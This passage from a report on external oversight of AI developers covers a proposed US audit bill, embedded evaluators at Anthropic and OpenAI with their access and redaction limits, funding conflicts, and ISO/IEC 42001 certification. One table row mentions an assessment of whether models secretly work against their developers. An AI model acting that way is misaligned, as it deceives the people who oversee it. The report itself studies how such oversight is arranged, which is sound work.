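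It is uncertain whether verifiers would be strict, since they may depend on a few very large clients. The bill would have Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, report every year on whether the firms that audit AI developers remained independent of those developers.

H.R. 9925 would give developers up to a year after it became law to publish a framework, and their annual audits would also begin within a year, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. The first audits could therefore be a year away even if Congress passed the bill soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to its committees on 23 July and that it was still pending there in September.

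### The assessors who arrived in autumn 2026

Developers began to let outsiders work inside their offices before any law required it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". The accord both companies signed later that month also calls for an independent auditor or evaluator.

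| Assessor | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic may redact narrow categories of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI may redact confidential information and must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can prove it independently |
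| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models work internally during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | It will publish some findings, but mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

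METR has the widest access at Anthropic. Its staff have company hardware and office space, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see this team's work.

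Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

At OpenAI, assessors must work within an agreed scope. Apollo, one of the assessors, can interview only approved employees. Apollo's staff must inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with any other employee who approaches them, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards exist yet for such work.

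The restrictions could hide problems that assessors did not know to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the US radio network NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to conceal things.

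But the assessors can disclose many of the limits on their work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce, the non-profit doing the assessment, does not have access comparable to an employee's. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report, so at least some directors will see the evidence that the public cannot.

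Outside investigators are also short of time and staff. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A full audit of a framework would probably involve far more records than this one incident did.

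The assessors differ in how they are funded. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for similar work, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

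Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better than funding its own evaluator. Environmental management certifiers face the same conflict of interest, because the firms they assess choose and pay them. An evaluator that takes no fee can still hesitate to criticise a developer if it fears losing access to the next model.

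None of the five arrangements includes an opinion on whether the developer complied with its framework as a whole. thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators could verify that it was keeping its safety commitments, and METR has enough access to try. As of early December 2026, METR does not seem to have published such an opinion.

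A developer that wanted an audit would first have to make its framework easier to audit. The auditor would need a list of requirements, a record of which version applied on which date, and a rule for resolving disagreements with the company over what a passage means. It would also need to know whether to judge the framework itself as well as compliance with it, which the White House accord does not ask auditors to do.

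### Certificates for AI management

Developers can already get a certificate for a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and accredited certifiers audit firms against it much as they do for ISO 14001.

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. It came from Schellman, the assessment firm whose chief executive later called for stricter rules for auditors under the White House accord. Google also has a certificate for some of its cloud AI services. Both developers were willing to let an outsider examine their management and to publicise the result, but neither published an audit of its safety framework at the time.

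Business customers probably explain part of the difference. Many already ask suppliers for information security certificates, and an AI certificate fits the same purchasing process. A hospital buying a chatbot can require ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but it would struggle to compare developers' thresholds for biological weapons.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains little on catastrophic risk. Firms must assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, but they set their own criteria for which risks are acceptable. They can also leave out some of the suggested controls if they justify the omission. The standard does not set a level of AI skill in biology or hacking at which a developer must add safeguards or stop training. A certifier could find that a developer had properly followed its process for assessing such a risk without judging whether the model was safe to release.
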